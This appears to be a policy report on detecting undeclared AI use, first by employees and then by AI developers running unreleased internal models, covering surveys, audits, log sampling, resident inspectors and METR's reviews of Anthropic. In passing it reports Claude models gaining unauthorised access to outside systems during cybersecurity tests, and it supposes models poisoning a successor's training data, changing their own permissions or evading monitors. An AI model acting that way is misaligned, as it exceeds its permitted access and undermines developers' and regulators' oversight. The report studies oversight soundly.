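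By December, 600 people declare their AI use and the hidden share is down to 44%. The October checks found 11 undeclared uses, more than in July, partly because the firm deliberately checked more managers' work. Five were in the 20 items written by managers and six in the other 80. Managers write about a tenth of all items, so the weighted rate of undeclared use is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 7.5%, or about 9%.

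The result is still mixed. The survey's estimate of hidden users is 480, up from 400 in January. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't show a fall. The firm may decide to accept this if most of the 480 are hiding help with drafting, but if they are uploading client data, it has a bigger problem than in January, regardless of how the share has changed.

### Reading the signs

A rise in declarations can mean that people have become more honest or that more of them use AI. In the example, the firm could learn only from the survey that hidden use had grown just as much as declarations by July. An employer that can't afford three surveys a year could skip the December one and keep the one at six months, when it still has time to change the plan.

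Fewer audit findings can mean that staff are complying more or that they are hiding their AI use better. To find out which, an employer can ask volunteers to use AI secretly in some of their work and see how many cases the checkers catch. Suppose the checkers catch ten of 20 test cases in January and four of 20 in July. If the firm's audits found 14 undeclared uses per 100 items in January and 8 in July, the true numbers would be about 28 and 40. Twenty test cases give only a rough estimate, but it could stop the firm from concluding too early that compliance has improved.

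Identical declarations, like the statement shared by 95 ICLR papers, suggest that people are filling them in only to meet the requirement. So do declarations that all arrive on the last day of the month or contain exactly the required minimum. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of behaviour at a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The company warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined them for repeated failures. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of each month, and 31% of them were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

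When the company halved the target, the share of such queries fell to 18%. The researchers estimate that the lower target cut each employee's queries by 29 a month, and that about 90% of the fall was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The company's target was for using AI, but an employer that sets a quota for declaring AI use could expect the same padding. A fall in declarations after the employer drops the quota, or stops asking about grammar checkers, may therefore be an improvement.

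### What happened in real organisations

A government department in the Australian state of Victoria took some of the steps in the worked example after a child-protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a court report. The state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024) describes the outcome. The department's logs showed that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website on a work device in the second half of 2023. In April 2024 the department emailed them to ask for examples of "constructive and safe" use, and ten replied.

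That is about 1%, compared with the quarter of hidden users who come forward in the invented amnesty. The offers differ, because an email asking for good examples gives people no reason to admit a bad one. Even so, the low response is a reason not to assume that people will answer just because the employer already has their names.

Senior staff also reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. They sometimes disagreed because they couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from a chatbot or from poor casework. Members of the worker's team had known about the ChatGPT use for about three to four months, possibly longer, so a confidential contact might have revealed it earlier.

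OVIC decided that guidance alone was not enough for child protection. It ordered the department to block a list of AI tools for its child protection staff until November 2026 and to report four times on how well the block worked. The block cannot cover a worker's own phone, so a drop in logged visits would not show that staff had stopped using the tools.

The 27 infrastructure operators in Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' study come closer to a combined scheme. Many used approved tools together with monitoring, training and selective blocking. But interviewees at 26 of the 27 described shadow AI as common, and it often continued after an approved tool was introduced. The remaining operator had blocked unapproved tools early, though its representative could report only what the organisation had observed. At one of the 26, data-leak detection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

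These accounts resemble the first half of the worked example more than the second. They are leaders' impressions, without figures from before and after, so they can't show how much the measures helped. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, reach a more confident conclusion with a model in which a ban barely changes the risk and layered controls reduce it substantially. But the model assumes that a ban comes with no technical controls and calculates the risk largely from how many of seven types of technical control are active, so the result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

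Gong and colleagues have the strongest evidence on how to revise a plan, because the company's branches lowered the target at different times and the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not. The firm in the worked example changed everything at once in August, so it can't tell whether the spreadsheet tool, the managers' declarations or the new checks made the difference. If it had introduced the spreadsheet tool in half its departments first, it would have had a fair idea of what the tool achieved.

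### Staff privacy

Combining measures creates a new privacy problem, because a declaration, a network log and an amnesty form may each reveal little but together can show what someone worked on, when, and what they were embarrassed about. The data-protection office should therefore keep the amnesty forms away from the people who choose targeted audits. Otherwise, staff who confessed will get more checks than those who kept quiet. The survey should ask for as few personal details as possible, because department, grade and age can together identify someone in a small office.

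Monitoring software can detect AI use without reading what people write. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, for example, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a detector they built for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. Every hour, it checks what is installed and which programs contact AI services. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice they must acknowledge, but doesn't block the agent.

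In tests on a single workstation, the detector found each of 12 test agents in most runs, but it found an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. If scans were independent, five would catch such an agent about 87% of the time. Tools like this can fill some gaps in network logs. The interviewees in Australia reported no hidden agents, but an organisation that relies mainly on network monitoring could easily miss them.

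### Senior staff and equal enforcement

In the surveys described earlier, managers used unapproved tools more than their staff did. Some evidence suggests that managers also worry less about the risks. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that 69% of senior executives put speed before security when they use AI, against 37% of frontline staff. The figures come from Teramind, which sells monitoring software. The article says the company surveyed 300 security leaders, so it is unclear how Teramind learned what frontline staff think.

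Help Net Security reports that decision-makers were more likely than other employees to believe that their organisation monitors AI use, and suggests that some avoid approved platforms because they don't want their names attached to what they do there. Telling them who can see the logs, and why, might help. Technical staff also need attention, because some of Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' interviewees described administrators who could install anything they liked and did so without approval.

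Enforcement can be unequal even when everyone faces the same rule. Checks that sample client work miss managers, as in the example, and office network logs are most likely to reveal AI use by people who do all their work on that network. A $5,000 fine is 10% of annual pay for someone who earns $50,000, but 2% for an executive who earns $250,000. A penalty set as a share of pay would be fairer, and so would one that affects everyone similarly, such as losing access to the tool for a month.

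The person who decides a case should not report to the person accused. For a director, that probably means someone on the board or from outside the firm. The employer can also publish how many checks it made, how many undeclared uses it found and how many led to a penalty, separately for managers and other staff. Suppose six of eight junior employees received a penalty and neither of two managers did. The cases may have differed, but the employer should be able to explain how. Colleagues might guess who the two managers are, so a small firm should combine the figures from several quarters before publishing them.

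## Overseeing AI developers' use of their own models

A regulator may have only five leading AI developers to oversee, and any of them could be running a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. The regulator may therefore learn less from surveys and random samples of work than a consulting firm with 2,000 staff would.

When a developer releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors compare it with their own. None of this happens with a model that stays inside the company. Such a model may also have fewer restrictions than a released one. Kwon and Casper describe developers using "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and letting models access private code and start training runs. If an unreleased model put a flaw into its successor's training data, the flaw could reach the public when the successor was released.

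Internal use also affects how fast AI advances. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

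### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the 2025 American and European rules: unclear scope, assessments made at a single point in time, and information that only the developer has.

It is unclear how far the law covers developers' internal use of their models, because many duties begin when a company deploys a model or puts it on the market, and internal use may involve neither. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. Both laws add separate duties for internal use, but these depend partly on whether the model is used "extensively", which neither law defines. If 30 engineers try a new model for a week and 300 use it every day a month later, neither law sets the point at which the developer should have reviewed the risks.

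The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts those built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption should not cover a model that speeds up the development of commercial products. On their plausible but untested reading, most internal models come under the act once the developer connects them to tools and makes them part of a working system.

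An assessment made at one point in time can soon be out of date, because an internal model can change every week. The EU code of practice asks for a new assessment after certain changes, such as access to more tools, and the two state laws let developers set their own criteria for when a change requires a new disclosure. In each case the developer judges whether a change is large enough. Suppose a developer reassesses a model only when a single update raises its score on a hacking test by at least five points. Twelve weekly updates that add one point each would raise the score by 12 points without triggering a new assessment. A better rule would compare each version with the last one assessed, so that the fifth update triggered a new assessment.

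The information gap is the hardest to close. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company and then demands documents. With an internal model, those documents contain the facts needed to establish that the law applies, such as how much computing power was used to train the model. AIREA, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and the model, but the department would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deploying models that break its rules would also not affect a model that never leaves the company.

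### What California, New York and the EU require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Reports on internal use | Published framework, confidential risk summary every three months | The same | High-level framework, with detailed reports only on models placed on the market |
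| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and an anonymous channel for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | No equivalent provisions | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
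| How the regulator learns who is covered | No register | Developers register and renew every two years | Developers notify the Commission of models above a computing threshold |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring its text closer to SB 53. The table describes the amended version. The EU code is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign it can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

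Both state laws require summaries of the developer's risk assessments but not the underlying test results, and neither provides for an independent check. New York's register identifies which companies the state should watch, but it doesn't list their internal systems. California's whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across an undeclared model while fixing a billing system may not be covered.

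The EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on topics including security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to an October Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). Such requests are an early step and don't imply that either company broke the rules. New York cannot yet enforce its RAISE Act, which has not taken effect.

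The size of the penalties matters a great deal because a developer can lose far more than an employee by declaring its AI use. SB 53 caps penalties at 1 million dollars per violation. If declaring a new internal model led to questions that delayed research and cost the developer 20 million dollars, hiding it would be cheaper even if California were certain to find out. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is 1.5 billion dollars for a company with sales of 50 billion. With the maximum fine, a 1.4% chance of being caught would make declaring cheaper. Actual fines may be much lower, and a company caught hiding a model would lose more than the fine, but the Californian cap looks too low for fines alone to persuade a large developer to declare its models.

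Kwon and Casper list several stronger options, including fines that scale with revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company has brought its internal use into compliance, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent that use. All of them still depend on someone discovering the violation.

### What developers could disclose

None of these rules sets out in detail what a report on internal use should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions about the models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. The questions also cover released models when the developer uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. That makes sense, because customer access to a model doesn't reduce the damage it can do to a training run.

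They would give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use changed significantly. If little had changed, it could mostly confirm its previous report.

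The question about human review is probably the most useful of the four, because its answer is a number that an inspector could check. A developer could answer the others in general terms. None of the four requires a list of the models in use, so a developer with four internal models could answer every question truthfully about three of them and never mention the fourth. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active and for how long, but gave this lower priority. An overseer worried about hidden use should give it the highest priority.

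Developers have serious reasons not to disclose some of this. Competitors who learned of a large training run, or of a shift in computing power towards internal research, would know something about a company's strategy months before a release, and might speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing such details after a delay or in summary form, and giving exact figures only to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality. This protects the secrets if the recipients can keep them, but Kwon and Casper note that developers worry that information held by a regulator could leak through a security breach or a public-records request.

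Security is a stronger objection to publishing information than to reporting it confidentially. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker or a misbehaving model avoid the monitors. General information about how the company trains models to behave well carries less risk. A regulator could therefore publish that a monitoring system exists and that outsiders have tested it, but keep the details of how it works confidential.

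The burden is harder to judge because the proposal doesn't estimate what the reports would cost. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a developer draws up an inventory of its internal models. Later reports could reuse test results and documents that large developers already produce. But some tests of a model's ability to do AI research need a lot of computing power, and frequent reporting could encourage hurried answers.

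Developers may also avoid looking for problems they would have to report. A rule requiring them to report any dangerous behaviour they find favours a company that runs two tests over one that runs 200. A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying a minimum set of tests and requiring developers to report all the results.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later prove them wrong. That seems too optimistic, because the record deters a false statement only if someone is likely to uncover the facts.

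### Why inspecting five firms isn't enough

Suppose a regulator inspects five developers once each and finds no violations. That sounds reassuring, but five results say little about how often violations happen. If each inspection had a 45% chance of finding a violation, all five would still be clean about 5% of the time, because 0.55 multiplied by itself five times is 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 45%. After n clean checks, the bound is

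1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The regulator has inspected every developer, so the remaining uncertainty is about what those firms do at other times. Inspecting each firm four times a year would give 20 results and lower the bound to about 14%, if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a firm that hides a model well in March is likely to hide it well in June.

Inside each company, however, staff and AI agents may use models millions of times a month. The regulator can draw 300 of these uses at random from one developer's log and check what the model did, who authorised it and whether the developer's reports cover it. If it finds no problems in any of the 300, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of that developer's logged uses have problems. Doing this at all five developers would take 1,500 checks.

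An upper bound of 1% on the violation rate still allows for up to 10,000 violations in a log of a million uses. If a check catches only half of the violations it examines, the bound doubles to 2%. Random checks are also poor at finding rare but serious events. If ten uses in a million were dangerous, 300 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. The regulator needs targeted searches for these events, such as a search for every case where a model changed its own permissions.

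Most importantly, the bound applies only to uses in the log. If 10% of all uses are missing from the log and could all be violations, 300 clean checks limit the overall violation rate only to about 11% (0.9 × 1% + 10%). Checking 3,000 logged uses instead would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the missing uses.

Even a developer that wants a complete record can miss part of it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering files for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and that these contained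 a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other incidents as serious.

Preparing files for an outsider exposed the gap in the original search, which suggests that outside reviews can help even when the reviewers find nothing themselves. Inspectors should draw their samples from the servers' request records, before the developer decides which requests are relevant.

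### Inspectors who stay

An inspector who works at the company can hear about a new model in a meeting, ask why it is missing from the latest report, and choose log entries to check without giving notice, while one who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. Placing three resident inspectors at each of five AI developers would take only 15 people, although finding 15 with the right skills might be difficult.

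In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly called for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team such access. The update also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

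Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the task and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. He also doubts METR's independence, quoting its own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The comparison with banks is weak on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors for findings it dislikes.

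The objection about friendships also applies to government inspectors who spend years in the same office as the people they inspect. Moving inspectors between developers every year or two would help, though they would need time to learn each new company's systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods before people move between auditing and the AI industry, disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

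### Computing records

Running a powerful model for thousands of staff and agents takes a lot of computing power, so a regulator can compare a developer's account of its computing with records from chip suppliers, electricity companies and cloud providers. Suppose those records suggest a capacity of 100 million chip-hours a month, and the developer accounts for 60 million hours of training, 25 million for customers, 8 million for staff use and 3 million for repairs and idle time. The regulator can then ask about the remaining 4 million.

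The difference might come from an undeclared model or from an error in estimating capacity. A developer could also disguise internal use by recording it as training. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving a violation. It will also miss a model that uses little computing power.

Computing records could also help clarify the laws' scope. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could start once the total computing power used to run a model internally passes a fixed limit. This is easier to check than whether use is "extensive". But ten dangerous experiments might stay under a limit that a million harmless requests to tidy code would exceed. A regulator could add a second trigger that applies the duties to any model with permission to change training code or start training runs, however little computing power it uses.

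### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits of leading AI developers. They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a minimum for all such developers. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no audit available today can rule out that a determined developer is hiding a model.

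A Level 2 audit would still make it harder to hide a model, because the auditor looks at the whole company and can compare computing use, staff interviews and security records. An auditor who examines only the model a company presents cannot find others. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse once those conditions are no longer met. For example, approval of a model that could only suggest code would end when the developer let the model run the code.

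A third-party compliance review checks only whether a developer follows its own published safety rules. It can reveal violations, but it is of little use if the rules require little. Anthropic has one framework for managing risk and another for showing that it complies with the law. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the second because it "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be reasonable when models change quickly, but a reviewer can't check compliance on internal deployments if the framework requires nothing there.

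### What METR saw at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including internal ones, with some material removed. METR reviewed the unpublished version of the section on misalignment, where models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The review was relatively light. The three reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and did not have the employee-like access that the company announced in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

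Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but they credited the models' limited abilities more than the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The public report left out examples that contributed to Jurkovic and colleagues' judgement that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only that report would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since they might help someone evade the monitors, but withholding them made its safeguards look better.

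Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes to wording and method, without altering its conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but a right of veto makes a set of published reviews hard to interpret. If reviewers wrote ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies blocked three of the critical ones, the public would see seven reviews, only one of them critical. Announcing each review before it starts would at least show how many were never published.

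METR had better access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

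The public learned much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions, and to say that information was missing and whether its findings depended on it. These terms are better than a veto, because readers at least know how much the findings depend on evidence they can't see.

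A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Developers usually decide for themselves whether they have reached such a threshold, and crossing it can bring extra work or restrictions, so that decision is a good subject for outside review.

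An earlier review also found a mistake in a company's account of its internal use. Anthropic's February report cited a staff survey on how employees used its models. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no, and that the survey was too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Some of that evidence would not have existed for a model that stayed inside the company.

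To judge whether the public version of a report is misleading, reviewers must also see the full version. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR both versions of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A regulator should get the full version too. Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence from the public, that it could help competitors, doesn't apply to an authority that can keep the evidence confidential.

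### Compulsory inspection or protected disclosure

One argument for compulsory inspection is that METR has only ever had access with a company's consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in early 2026 of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies took part, which is a better response than many voluntary schemes get. But a developer with something serious to hide can decline, agree to a review of everything else, or end the arrangement when the findings become awkward.

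Supporters of protected voluntary disclosure expect people to be more open with a reviewer who cannot punish them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that confidential reviews can lead to more open discussion because companies worry less about their reputations. Outside evaluators may also have more technical skill than a new government office, and they can begin without waiting for a law. Amodei argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible practices work. This could be true of practices that competitors can adopt cheaply, but it is less likely for disclosures that cause a company to lose its lead.

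Kwon and Casper see penalties and incentives as complementary, with penalties securing a minimum of disclosure and incentives encouraging companies to disclose more. Brundage and colleagues propose a middle route in which governments could require independent private audits of any developer that wants to sell to them. This would reach developers that depend on government contracts, but a company that used its best model only for its own research might not need such contracts.

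A sensible approach is to require developers to disclose the facts that reveal a model's existence, and to protect them when they are candid about what went wrong. Developers would have to list every internal model above a set level of capability or computing power, keep complete logs, and let inspectors sample them. They could have 60 days from the start of this duty to list previously undisclosed models without penalty. After that, a safe harbour could cover engineers' honest mistakes and near misses, provided the developer reported them promptly and fixed the problem. It should not cover leaving a model off the list, because inspectors can't sample the logs of a model they don't know about.
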